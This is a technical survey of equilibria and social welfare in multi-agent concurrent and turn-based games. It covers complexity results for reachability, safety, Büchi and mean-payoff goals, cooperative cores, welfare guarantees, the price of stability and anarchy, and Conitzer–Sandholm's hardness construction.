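The hardness proof for reachability goals translates a propositional formula into a game. For the formula "(X₁ or X₂) and (not X₁ or not X₂)", the game has one agent for each of the two clauses and a third agent, the guide, who makes all the moves. The guide first moves to state X₁ or state "not X₁", then to state X₂ or state "not X₂". Each clause agent wants the run to visit a state named in its clause. Every state is a target for the guide.

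| Guide's choices | First clause agent satisfied? | Second clause agent satisfied? | Satisfied agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | yes | no | 2 |
| X₁, not X₂ | yes | yes | 3 |
| not X₁, X₂ | yes | yes | 3 |
| not X₁, not X₂ | no | yes | 2 |

The guide is always satisfied and the clause agents have no choices, so all four runs are equilibrium runs. Therefore, an equilibrium that satisfies all three agents exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. No assignment makes the formula "X₁ and not X₁" true, so the guide can satisfy only one of the two clause agents, and at most two of the three agents are satisfied.

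A planner who could dictate every move would face the same difficulty here, so it does not come from self-interest. In mean-payoff games with a GR(1) specification, however, the equilibrium condition causes the difficulty.

For safety goals, an algorithm can easily decide whether a run can satisfy every agent by deleting all unsafe states and checking whether an infinite path remains. The hard cases have thresholds below the number of agents. Bhaduri's proof uses two agents for each variable, one that is unsatisfied if the run ever visits X and one that is unsatisfied if it ever visits "not X". The guide first picks X or "not X" for every variable, which leaves at least one agent of each pair unsatisfied. It then visits one literal from every clause. If these visits don't contradict its earlier picks, no more agents become unsatisfied. With n variables, n + 1 of the 2n + 1 agents can be satisfied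 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same construction works for co-Büchi goals because the guide repeats its tour forever.

### Guessing a run and checking it

To show that counting is in NP for reachability goals, Bhaduri changes one step of an algorithm by Bouyer and colleagues. In a game with m states, it works as follows:

1. Guess an ultimately periodic run that satisfies at least v agents, with at most about m² steps in its start and in its cycle.
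2. For the agents that the run leaves unsatisfied, compute the positions from which the others can keep a deviator away from its targets forever.
3. Accept the run if every possible deviation from it leads to such a position.

Bhaduri's change is the count in the first step. Short runs are enough because we can shorten any equilibrium run without changing which states it visits or which ones recur. The shortened run uses only moves from the original, so it gives no agent a new opportunity to deviate.

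The second step starts from the positions where the deviator has reached a target. It repeatedly adds the positions from which the deviator can force play into those already found, until none are left to add. The other agents can keep the deviator away from its targets in every remaining position.

Punishment takes more work when agents have safety goals, because the other agents have to force a visit to one of the deviator's unsafe states. If they cannot tell which of k suspects deviated, they have to do this for each suspect and remember which ones they have already punished. There are 2ᵏ possible sets of punished suspects, but as in the suspect game, the input already lists at least that many transitions. With co-Büchi goals, the punishers have to keep returning to each suspect's unsafe states forever. They can take the suspects in turn, so they only need to remember whose turn it is.

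### Büchi goals and parts of components

Büchi goals are easier because they never conflict within a strongly connected component of the graph. A run that keeps visiting every state of the component meets every Büchi goal that any run can meet there. A planner can therefore count the satisfied agents for each reachable component and pick the component with the highest count.

Bhaduri's algorithm for equilibria also starts from the components. For each component that can satisfy at least v agents, it checks whether some equilibrium satisfies exactly the agents that the whole component satisfies. The algorithm therefore misses equilibria that stay in part of a component, for example in a game with three agents and three states.

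| State | Who moves | Possible next states | Whose target |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (start) | Agent 1 | a, b | Agent 1 |
| b | Agent 2 | a, c | Agent 3 |
| c | nobody | c | Agent 2 |

The components are {a, b}, which satisfies agents 1 and 3, and {c}, which satisfies agent 2. No equilibrium satisfies exactly agents 1 and 3, because the run would have to keep visiting b, where agent 2 could go to c instead. No equilibrium satisfies exactly agent 2 either, because agent 1 could stay in a. The algorithm therefore returns no for v = 1, but staying forever in a is an equilibrium that satisfies agent 1. Agent 2 cannot deviate from it because it never gets to move.

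The problem is still in P, because a more careful search by Bouyer and colleagues finds such equilibria in polynomial time. For each component, the search identifies the agents that a run through all the component's states would leave unsatisfied, then deletes the states and moves that would give any of these agents a successful deviation. If the deletions break the component up, the search must repeat both steps on each piece, because a smaller piece may satisfy fewer agents, and the newly unsatisfied ones may have deviations of their own. The pieces never overlap, so there are few of them.

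In the example, the component {a, b} leaves agent 2 unsatisfied, and agent 2 could deviate at b. The search deletes b and continues with a alone. That piece leaves agents 2 and 3 unsatisfied, but neither can deviate there, so the search keeps it. The search also keeps c, but no equilibrium run leads there from a, so the highest count is 1. Every equilibrium confined to some part of a component lies within a piece that the search keeps, and a larger piece satisfies at least as many agents. Comparing the counts of the reachable pieces therefore gives the best equilibrium.

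### Pareto-optimal equilibria

Counting treats all agents as interchangeable. A designer who doesn't want to trade one agent's goal against another's can ask for a Pareto-optimal equilibrium instead. Bhaduri calls an equilibrium Pareto optimal if no run, in equilibrium or not, satisfies all the same agents and at least one more. A run that satisfies the largest possible number of agents is Pareto optimal, but a Pareto-optimal run may satisfy far fewer.

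Some games have equilibria, but none that are Pareto optimal. In the three-state game, every equilibrium satisfies only agent 1, while the run that alternates between a and b satisfies agents 1 and 3.

Bhaduri states that deciding whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists is in P for Büchi goals and PSPACE-complete for Muller goals. For reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals, the paper states that the problem is NP-hard and can be solved in polynomial time with queries to an NP oracle, where later queries may depend on earlier answers. The same upper bound holds for parity goals.

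The procedure behind the upper bounds finds the largest number of agents that any equilibrium satisfies, then checks whether some run satisfies more. If one does, the procedure answers that no equilibrium is Pareto optimal. This answer can be wrong, because Pareto optimality depends on which agents are satisfied, not only on how many. Suppose agent 1 chooses at the start between two permanent states, one that satisfies only agent 1 and one that satisfies only agents 2 and 3. Agent 1 chooses the first in every equilibrium. These equilibria are Pareto optimal, because the other run leaves agent 1 unsatisfied, but the procedure answers that they are not, because the other run satisfies two agents instead of one.

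The check for better runs can also miss some when agents have reachability goals, because it looks for a single component that contains the targets of enough agents, but a run can visit targets in different components. In the two-clause game, every state is its own component and none satisfies all three agents, although two of the runs do. The version that Bhaduri submitted to the GandALF conference in 2025 contains the same Pareto procedure and the incomplete search for Büchi goals.

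Most of the upper bounds change little when we compare sets of satisfied agents. For Büchi goals, an algorithm can take each reachable component whose set of satisfied agents is maximal and check whether some equilibrium satisfies exactly that set. There are at most as many components as states, so the problem stays in P. For reachability, safety, co-Büchi and parity goals, an algorithm can guess the set of satisfied agents, then use NP queries to check that some equilibrium satisfies exactly this set and that no run satisfies a strict superset. This places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, which contains every problem solvable in polynomial time with NP queries and may contain others. For Muller goals, the same method works in polynomial space.

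The hardness proofs have a gap too. Bhaduri reuses the games built from formulas, claiming that they have a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But every run of these games is an equilibrium run, and since there are only finitely many sets of satisfied agents, at least one is not contained in a larger one. A Pareto-optimal equilibrium therefore exists even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, both of the guide's choices lead to a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in the game for "X₁ and not X₁". In the game for Muller goals, exactly one side wins each run, so every run is Pareto optimal.

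For reachability goals, we can close the gap with a construction that Bouyer and colleagues use to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has any equilibrium. We add an agent whose only target is the state where the guide starts. Before play reaches that state, the new agent plays one round of matching pennies with each clause agent in turn. If the coins match, play continues. Otherwise, play ends in a state that satisfies the clause agent but not the new agent.

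No equilibrium ends in one of these rounds, because the new agent could have matched all the coins. No equilibrium leaves a clause agent unsatisfied, because that agent could have ended play in its own round. Every equilibrium therefore satisfies everyone and so is Pareto optimal. An equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same construction works for Muller goals, but it doesn't carry over directly to safety and co-Büchi goals. Deciding whether a run can satisfy everyone is easy for those goals, so their lower bounds need a different argument.

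### Costs of reaching a target

Bhaduri takes the term "relevant equilibria", meaning equilibria with high welfare or Pareto optimality, from earlier work on turn-based games. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which each agent has a set of target states, and analyses the complexity of deciding whether relevant equilibria exist. Such games always have a Nash equilibrium, and even a subgame-perfect one, so the existence of an equilibrium does not show that a system is well designed. The same game may have one equilibrium that satisfies nobody and another that satisfies several agents, as with the document that Adélaïde and Barthélémy can sign.

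In the version with costs, agents want to reach their targets at low cost, as in the games of Almagor and colleagues. An agent that never arrives has infinite cost, which makes it harder to choose a welfare function. Suppose one equilibrium brings two of three agents to their targets at costs of 3 and 4, and another brings only one agent there, at a cost of 1. Both totals are infinite, so the sum does not distinguish the two equilibria. If we add up only the finite costs, the second looks better, although it satisfies fewer agents. A designer can avoid both problems by comparing the number of satisfied agents first and breaking ties by the total of the finite costs.

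Pareto optimality needs no such rule, because it compares each agent's cost only with its own cost on other runs. With two agents, runs with costs (2, 5) and (3, 3) can both be Pareto optimal, and a run with costs (3, 5) is worse than either.

### Groups that deviate together

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by deviating alone, so permanent downloading is an equilibrium in the file-sharing network. Agents that could make a binding agreement would take turns instead. *Cooperative concurrent games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) extends rational verification to agents that can make such agreements. It does not specify how the agents enforce these agreements, but they might use contracts.

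Their main concept is the core, a standard idea from cooperative game theory. It contains the choices of strategies from which no group of agents can benefit by deviating together. In a concurrent game, what a group gains depends on how the remaining agents respond, so Gutierrez and colleagues count a deviation as beneficial only if the group gains whatever the others do. When each agent's goal is either met or missed, only unsatisfied agents can gain. A choice of strategies is then in the core if no group of agents it leaves unsatisfied has a joint strategy that guarantees the goals of all its members.

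Permanent downloading is not in the core of the file-sharing game, because the two agents can guarantee both their goals by taking turns. Under this definition, whether strategies are in the core depends only on which agents the resulting run satisfies. Threats built into the strategies don't matter, because a deviating group has to succeed against every possible response.

This makes the core more permissive than Nash equilibrium in one respect. In the three-state game, alternating between a and b satisfies agents 1 and 3 but is not an equilibrium run, because agent 2 would go to c at the first opportunity. The run is still in the core, because agent 1 could stay in a from the start, so agent 2 cannot guarantee its goal. The best equilibrium satisfies only one agent.

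The core is also never empty under this definition, although some games have no Nash equilibrium. Let C be a largest group that can guarantee all its members' goals (C may be empty), and suppose it does so. If some group D of the unsatisfied agents could also guarantee its members' goals, then C and D could use their strategies together and guarantee the goals of both, so C would not be a largest such group.

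### Which responses are credible

Requiring a deviation to succeed against every response can be too strict, because some responses would hurt the agents who make them. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore give a second definition that requires it to succeed only against credible responses. A response is credible if it leaves the remaining agents no worse off than before the deviation.

For example, suppose agent 1 can stay where it is, which satisfies only agent 2, or hand the next move to agent 2. Agent 2 can then accept, which satisfies both, or refuse, which satisfies neither.

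| Run | Satisfied agents | Equilibrium run? | In the core, all responses? | In the core, credible responses only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 accepts | 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 refuses | none | no | no | no |

If agent 1 stays, it can't guarantee its goal by deviating, because agent 2 might refuse. But if agent 2 refused, it would fail to meet a goal that it now meets. Once we disregard that response, agent 1 has a beneficial deviation, and only the run that satisfies both agents remains. Agent 2's threat to refuse is the kind that subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes.

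With LTL goals, the problems that Gutierrez and colleagues study range from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME (triply exponential time). High complexity is hard to avoid because even deciding whether a single agent can guarantee its goal is the LTL synthesis problem, which is 2EXPTIME-complete. They describe the core in the logic ATL*, which extends temporal logic with formulas ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, meaning that the group C has strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do. A run is in the core if, for every group C of agents whose goals it does not satisfy, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(every member of C meets its goal) is false in the initial state.

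A designer may not need protection against groups of every size, for instance if large groups would find it hard to coordinate. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) considers mean-payoff games and equilibria that withstand deviations by groups of a given size k.

### Stable outcomes with few satisfied agents

A run in the core may satisfy few agents. Suppose agent 1 chooses between a run that satisfies only itself and one that satisfies only the n − 1 other agents. Only the first run is in the core, because agent 1 can guarantee its own goal, while the others have no moves and so cannot guarantee anything. With 100 agents, the only run in the core therefore satisfies one agent, although a planner could satisfy 99. Considering only credible responses does not change this, since the other agents have no responses.

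A run in the core may not be Pareto optimal. If agent 1 chooses between satisfying only itself and satisfying everyone, both runs are in the core. Agent 1 gains nothing from the run that satisfies everyone, and the agents that would gain cannot bring it about.

Gutierrez and colleagues also study the core with mean payoffs, where its relation to total welfare depends on the units in which each agent's payoff is measured. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself 1, and the two together can choose any run. Permanent defection is not in the core, since both would gain by cooperating. The core consists of the runs that give each agent at least 1 and that no other run improves for both. They include CC forever, with payoffs (3, 3), and the cycle that plays CC once and DC twice, with payoffs (4⅓, 1).

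Multiplying the second agent's weights by 10 changes neither the core nor the equilibria, but it does change the sums. The cycle of one CC and two DC now totals 14⅓, while the cycle of one CC and two CD totals 44⅓. Both cycles are in the core. The second agent cannot persuade the first to switch from the former to the latter, because the first agent's payoff would fall from 4⅓ to 1 and the agreement provides no way to compensate it.

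## The best and worst welfare that self-interest allows

Even if some equilibrium reaches a welfare threshold, the agents may not play it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they may settle into cooperation, where their payoffs sum to 6, or into permanent defection, where they sum to 2. A designer therefore needs to know the worst equilibrium as well as the best.

For a game G, a specification φ and a welfare function, Gutierrez and colleagues define two values:

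- MaxNE(G, φ) is the highest welfare of any Nash equilibrium whose run satisfies φ.
- MinNE(G, φ) is the lowest welfare of any such equilibrium.

Either the best or the worst value may be a limit that finite-state equilibria approach but never reach. When welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs and there is no specification, the best and worst values are 6 and 2 in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. They are 44⅓ and 11 when the second agent's weights are ten times as large. Permanent defection by both agents is the worst equilibrium in both versions, because each agent can secure the payoff it gets there whatever the other does.

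The same reasoning gives a quick lower bound in any mean-payoff game. In an equilibrium, every agent gets at least its punishment value in the initial state, since otherwise it could do better by changing its strategy. The sum of the agents' payoffs is therefore at least the sum of these values. This bound is exact in both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be far too low in other games. For example, if agent 1 chooses between staying forever in a state with payoffs (1, 5) and staying forever in one with payoffs (0, 0), the punishment values are 1 and 0, so the bound is 1. But agent 1 chooses the first state in every equilibrium, so the only equilibrium sum is 6.

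### A guarantee for every equilibrium

A cautious designer can require every equilibrium that satisfies φ to have welfare greater than t. This requirement fails exactly when some equilibrium satisfies φ and has welfare of at most t. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is the second version of the welfare threshold problem, so an algorithm for that problem also checks the requirement if we reverse its answer.

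For both the sum and the minimum, the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete with an LTL specification and NP-complete with a GR(1) specification. Checking the guarantee amounts to swapping the yes and no answers. For LTL this takes no extra memory, so checking the guarantee is also PSPACE-complete. For GR(1) it is coNP-complete, so a failed guarantee has a short proof. The proof is a single bad equilibrium, which the designer can inspect like a counterexample from a model checker.

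To guarantee welfare of at least t, instead of more than t, the algorithm has to look for an equilibrium with welfare strictly below t. The linear program from the threshold procedure has no strict inequalities, but when welfare is the sum, it can instead require a cycle's total shortfall to be at least 1. This shortfall is Σₑ xₑ · (t − w(s(e))), where the variable xₑ counts how often the cycle uses edge e. If the shortfall is positive, multiplying all the variables by a large enough number makes it at least 1 without violating any other constraint.

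The guarantee does not cover equilibria that violate φ. A designer who also wants every equilibrium to satisfy φ must solve A-Nash too. The combined problem stays in PSPACE for LTL and in coNP for GR(1).

A guarantee can also be true but nearly useless. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the specification GF CC requires the agents to cooperate infinitely often. Every finite-state equilibrium that satisfies it has a sum greater than 2, because its cycle contains CC at least once. But a cycle with one CC and 99 DDs is an equilibrium run with a sum of 2.04, and longer cycles with a single CC bring the sum as close to 2 as we like. Computing MinNE by bisection is therefore safer than testing a single threshold.

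Brice studies the same kind of guarantee for one agent's payoff in turn-based games, and proves that checking it is coNP-complete for Nash equilibria with mean payoffs. The result also applies to total welfare, since a designer can add an agent that never moves and receives the sum of the others' weights.

### Guarantees without any equilibrium

A welfare guarantee holds trivially when a game has no equilibrium, as does a positive answer to A-Nash. Repeated matching pennies with deterministic strategies has no equilibrium, so the guarantee holds even for a threshold of one million.

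In general, the designer has to check separately that some equilibrium satisfies φ, which is the E-Nash problem. A meaningful guarantee therefore requires one check in NP and one in coNP if the specification is in GR(1). If it is in LTL, both checks are in PSPACE.

If the check fails, the designer knows that the guarantee is empty but not what the agents will do. Brice addresses this problem for subgame-perfect equilibria, which some turn-based mean-payoff games lack. The following game shows how that can happen:

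- In state a, agent 1 can stop, which pays (1, 1) forever, or pass the move to agent 2 in state b.
- In state b, agent 2 can stop, which pays (2, 2) forever, or pass the move back to agent 1 in state a.
- If both always pass, the payoffs are (0, 3).

If agent 1 were never going to stop, agent 2 would keep passing to get 3, and agent 1 would do better to stop. Agent 1 must therefore plan to stop at infinitely many of its turns. Agent 2 would then stop just before each of those turns, to get 2 instead of 1. But then agent 1 would do better to keep passing until agent 2 stops, also getting 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so every guarantee about all such equilibria holds vacuously, including one that the sum exceeds 100.

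In the thesis's example, an agent that never moves and always receives 0 passes a test for a payoff greater than 1. A designer who relied on such tests would have a reason to prefer systems to which the other agents have no rational response, which Brice calls the temptation of chaos.

To remedy this, Brice considers the behaviour closest to being rational. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating in any subgame. Brice proves that every turn-based mean-payoff game has a least ε for which such an equilibrium exists, and applies the guarantee to all equilibria with this ε. In the passing game, the least ε is 1. If both agents plan to stop at every opportunity, agent 1 can gain 1 by passing and agent 2 can gain nothing. The equilibria with ε = 1 have sums of 2, 3 and 4, so the repaired guarantee holds only for thresholds below 2.

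The repair makes the problem harder. Without it, the guarantee for subgame-perfect equilibria is coNP-complete. With it, the problem is complete for the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with queries to an NP oracle. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Ask the oracle whether an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium exists for various values of ε, and find the least one by repeated halving. Brice proves that this number has polynomially many digits, so polynomially many queries are enough.
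2. Ask once more whether some equilibrium with the least ε gives the agent in question at most t.

To show that the oracle is needed, Brice translates a propositional formula into a game. The binary digits of the game's least ε give the first assignment that satisfies the formula, when assignments are listed in order with false before true. For example, if that assignment makes three variables false, true and true, the least ε is 0/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

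Applying a single ε to all agents assumes that their gains are comparable. If agent 1's payoffs in the passing game were ten times as large, the least ε would still be 1, but permanent passing would no longer qualify because agent 1 could gain 10 by stopping.

The same idea makes sense for Nash equilibria in repeated matching pennies. Each agent could get 1 by deviating, and the payoffs add up to 1, so the least ε is ½. With this ε, the only remaining runs give each agent ½, and the repaired guarantee for the minimum holds for every threshold below ½.

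### The price of stability and the price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists often compare equilibria with the planner's optimum by means of two ratios. When higher welfare is better and all the values are positive, the definitions are:

price of stability = planner's optimum / highest equilibrium welfare

price of anarchy = planner's optimum / lowest equilibrium welfare

Both ratios are at least 1. The price of stability measures the loss that remains if someone can steer the agents to the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy measures the loss if they end up in the worst one. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the comparison with the worst equilibrium in 1999. The table gives both ratios for the two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

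| Welfare function and payoffs | Planner's optimum | Highest in equilibrium | Lowest in equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum, rescaled | 50 | 44⅓ | 11 | 1.13 | 4.55 |
| Minimum, original | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 4.6875 | 4⅓ | 1 | 1.08 | 4.69 |

In the original game, self-interested agents lose no welfare if they coordinate well and two-thirds of the possible welfare if they coordinate badly. The price of stability and the price of anarchy both rise if the second agent measures its payoff in smaller units, although the equilibria stay the same. A price of anarchy of 4.55 in one system and 3 in another is therefore not evidence that agents in the first behave worse.

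The ratios also depend on where zero lies on the payoff scales. If we add 10 to every weight in the original game, cooperation totals 26 and permanent defection 22, so the price of anarchy for the sum falls from 3 to about 1.18. If we subtract 1 from every original weight, permanent defection totals 0 and the ratio becomes infinite. Multiplying both agents' payoffs by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. Ratios are most informative when zero has a meaning of its own, as it does for travel times or amounts of money.

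For mean payoffs, the complexity of bounding the ratios for the sum also follows from the threshold problems. Let P be the planner's optimum among runs that satisfy a GR(1) specification. An algorithm can compute P in polynomial time. If the agents can reach MaxNE, the price of stability is at most r exactly when some equilibrium has a sum of at least P/r, and checking this is in NP. If the game has an equilibrium that satisfies the specification, the price of anarchy is at most r exactly when no such equilibrium has a sum below P/r, and checking this is in coNP. With LTL specifications, both problems are in PSPACE.

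### When costs accumulate

The two ratios can be far larger in the games of Almagor and colleagues, where agents pay for every move until they reach a target. Low costs are better here, so the ratios put the equilibrium's total cost on top and the lowest possible total below. One of the paper's examples has two agents and a large number W:

1. At the start, each agent chooses 0 or 1. If both choose 0, play moves to a state where they choose again and both reach their target. One pays 1 and the other pays nothing, depending on whether their choices match.
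2. If either agent chooses 1 at the start, both pay W and play moves to a waiting state.
3. In the waiting state, both reach their target at no further cost if both choose 0. Otherwise, they each pay another W and stay where they are.

The lowest possible total is 1, but no equilibrium achieves it, because on the cheap route the agent that pays 1 could always avoid paying by switching its choice. In the best equilibrium, both agents choose 1 at the start and 0 in the waiting state. Neither can avoid the expensive route alone, because a single 1 is enough to send them there. The total is 2W, so the price of stability is 2W. This price can be exponentially large relative to the length of the game's description. For example, W can exceed one million with only 20 binary digits, which gives a price of stability above two million.

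The price of anarchy in this game is infinite. Both agents can choose 1 in the waiting state for any number of rounds before switching to 0. Neither agent can leave earlier on its own, so any such delay can occur in an equilibrium, and equilibrium costs have no upper limit. In a mean-payoff game, a finite delay would not affect welfare.

Almagor and colleagues state that the price of stability is never more than exponential, but this bound fails in some games. They argue that a Pareto-optimal equilibrium can bring each agent that reaches its target there in at most as many steps as the number of agents times the number of states. The argument works if some equilibrium brings everyone to a target. Suppose instead that agent 1 can reach its own target at a cost of 1, which strands agent 2 forever, or a shared target at a cost of 2. Agent 1 always chooses its own target, so agent 2's cost is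 infinite in every equilibrium. The planner could bring both agents to the shared target for a total of 2, so even the price of stability is infinite.

The same paper's results on finding equilibria show that the price of stability is easy to compute when the number of agents is fixed and costs are small. The equilibrium with the lowest total cost is always Pareto optimal among equilibria, so it is enough to list the Pareto-optimal ones. Almagor and colleagues show that an algorithm can do this in polynomial time under these conditions, because few combinations of the agents' costs are possible. With two agents, 100 states and costs of at most 10 per move, their bound allows at most 2,000 values per agent, or 4 million pairs. A shortest-path search that records which agents have arrived then finds the planner's optimum.

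Large costs make the problem hard even for two agents. Almagor and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums. The agents go through the list and decide which of them incurs each number as a cost. At the start, either agent can instead steer play to an alternative where its own cost is S, half the list's total, and the other agent's cost is S + 1. Each agent's cost is therefore at most S in any equilibrium, and their costs for the list sum to 2S, so each must be exactly S. The alternative contains no equilibrium, because the agent with cost S + 1 could switch its choice and reduce its cost to S. An equilibrium exists exactly when an equal split does, so even deciding whether the price of stability is defined is NP-hard.

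The bound on the number of steps does not help with the price of anarchy, because the worst equilibrium is usually not Pareto optimal and can be arbitrarily long, as in the waiting state.

### How agents settle on one equilibrium

The gap between the two prices matters only if the agents might reach a worse equilibrium. The simplest way to avoid this is for a designer or standards body to publish one equilibrium as a recommendation. If every agent expects the others to follow it, no agent gains by departing from it. For software, the recommendation can be the system's default strategy.

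A recommendation may still have to favour some agents over others. In another game of Almagor and colleagues, two agents pass through n stages, and at each stage one of them pays a cost, which starts at 1 and doubles every stage. Every division of these costs is an equilibrium, because each agent can threaten to make the last step very expensive for both. With 10 stages, the game has 1,024 equilibrium outcomes, ranging from one agent paying everything to the other doing so. The total cost is always 1,023, so both prices are 1 and utilitarian welfare gives no reason to prefer any of the outcomes.

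Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, compare several rules for making such choices. Their two agents travel from separate starting points to separate targets, and each wants to arrive early. At some nodes, for example where a traveller has to open a gate, passing together is faster than passing alone. Each agent chooses its whole route in advance.

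Shedlezki and Agmon prove that this game always has an equilibrium in deterministic strategies. If the agents cooperate in equilibrium, they meet once, travel together and then separate for good. For each node where they might separate, at most one equilibrium matters, because it is at least as fast for both agents as any other in which they separate there. An algorithm can therefore list these equilibria in polynomial time. When several remain, one agent can arrive earlier only if the other arrives later.

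The agents can choose an equilibrium by a convention, such as minimising the total travel time or the longer of the two times. They can also use a shared lottery over the equilibria and set its probabilities by a bargaining rule. Shedlezki and Agmon measure each agent's gain as the time it saves compared with travelling alone, and consider four rules: the Nash product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the egalitarian minimum and the utilitarian sum.

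Their experiments use grid maps from a standard collection for path planning. They sampled 100 scenarios for each setting of two factors, the share of nodes where cooperation helps and the amount of time it saves. They used about 3,500 scenarios for route length and about 2,500 for the distance between routes. In scenarios with more than one equilibrium, all the selection rules led to nearly the same travel times for each agent, close to those under the planner's optimum.

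When cooperation helped at more than half of the nodes, the price of anarchy rose sharply, while the total times under the selection rules hardly changed relative to the optimum. Agreeing on a rule therefore mattered much more than which rule the agents chose. The experiments probably understate the harm from failing to agree, because they compute the price of anarchy only from equilibria for which no other equilibrium is better for both agents. Two agents that follow different equilibria may also end up with a pair of routes that is not an equilibrium.

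Both travellers measure their gains in the same units of time, so the similarity of the rules may not extend to agents with different payoff scales. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can apply the four rules to the equilibrium runs and measure each agent's gain over permanent defection.

| Rule | Original payoffs | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3, 3 | 3, 30 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3, 3 | 3, 30 |
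| Egalitarian | 3, 3 | 4.125, 13.125 |
| Utilitarian | 3, 3 | 1, 43⅓ |

All the rules select permanent cooperation in the original game. After the rescaling, the first two rules still do, but the egalitarian rule favours the first agent and the utilitarian rule leaves it with no gain. The first agent would therefore have a strong reason to argue about the choice of rule.

Agents may also reach an equilibrium by learning, without any agreement. Which one they reach can then depend on where they start. Suppose a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs for ten rounds at a time, and owners gradually switch to whichever machine earns more. The conditional machine earns 30 against its own kind and 9 against the unconditional machine, which always defects. The unconditional machine earns 14 against the conditional one and 10 against its own kind. If x is the share of conditional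 machines, they earn more when

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

which holds when x is greater than 1/17. A population with more than about 6% conditional machines moves towards cooperation, and one with fewer moves towards permanent defection. Nobody in this process compares the welfare of the two equilibria.

A designer who controls one of the agents can also commit it to a strategy that leaves the others no bad equilibrium. If the first agent must use the conditional machine, the second agent gets 3 by always cooperating and at most 1 if it ever defects. Every best response leads to permanent cooperation, so the lowest equilibrium sum rises from 2 to 6 without any change to the payoffs. To check a given commitment, Brice builds the machine into the game's graph and tests the guarantee on the result. Finding a suitable commitment is harder, and Brice leaves open whether any algorithm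 can decide in general if one exists in mean-payoff games.

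## Welfare and equilibrium in one-shot games with randomised choices

Repeated matching pennies has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so every guarantee about welfare in its equilibria holds trivially. This cannot happen when agents play a finite game once and may randomise, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy gives each of an agent's actions a probability. The agents draw their actions independently, and a payoff table lists every agent's payoff for each joint action. Each agent tries to maximise its expected payoff. When matching pennies is played once, both agents choose heads with probability ½ in equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of ½.

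### Three tasks of different difficulty

Randomising only averages the entries of the payoff table, so the highest total payoff a planner can achieve is the largest total in any single entry. A program can find it by reading the table once.

Finding an equilibrium is harder, even when any equilibrium will do. With two agents, the task is complete for the class PPAD, in which a simple argument about paths guarantees that a solution exists. The argument uses a huge directed graph in which every node has at most one edge in and one edge out. A path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere, but following it to its end may take exponentially many steps. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems or shown that they are NP-hard.

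The third task is the welfare threshold problem, with a threshold k. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that problems of this kind are NP-hard even with only two agents. The two-agent threshold problem is also in NP, because an algorithm can guess which actions each agent uses with positive probability and check the guess with a linear program. In equilibrium, each agent is indifferent between the actions it uses and prefers no other action. These conditions are linear because an agent's expected payoff from each action is a linear function of the other agent's probabilities. The threshold adds one more constraint. However, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible guesses when two agents have 30 actions each.

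### A formula as a payoff table

Conitzer and Sandholm's *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2008) uses one construction to prove that the threshold problem and several related problems are hard. The construction turns a propositional formula with n variables into a game between two agents with the same options. Each agent can choose a literal (such as X₁ or "not X₁"), a variable, a clause, or an extra action f. The number ε is small and positive.

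| Agent's own action | Other agent's action | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Any literal except its negation | n − 1 |
| Literal | Its negation, a variable or a clause | n − 4 |
| Variable | Literal of another variable | n |
| Variable | One of its own literals | 0 |
| Clause | Literal outside the clause | n |
| Clause | Literal in the clause | 0 |
| Variable or clause | Variable or clause | n − 4 |
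| Anything but f | f | 0 |
| f | Anything but f | n − 1 |
| f | f | ε |

Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula, and both agents choose each of its n true literals with probability 1/n. Each agent then gets n − 1, and neither can get more on average by switching to another action. Choosing a variable yields 0 with probability 1/n and n otherwise, which averages n − 1. Choosing a clause averages at most n − 1, because the clause contains at least one true literal.

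The variables and clauses give the agents a reason to deviate when their literals do not form a satisfying assignment. If an agent chooses the two literals of some variable with a combined probability below 1/n, the other gains by choosing that variable. If the agents' literals leave a clause unsatisfied, an agent can get n by choosing that clause. Apart from the equilibria that correspond to satisfying assignments, the only equilibrium is for both agents to play f, which gives each a payoff of ε. An equilibrium whose payoffs sum to at least 2n − 2 therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

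No entry in the table totals more than 2n − 2, so the problem is hard even if the designer already knows the planner's optimum and asks only whether an equilibrium reaches it. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) makes this point about an earlier version of the construction. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether the price of stability is 1.

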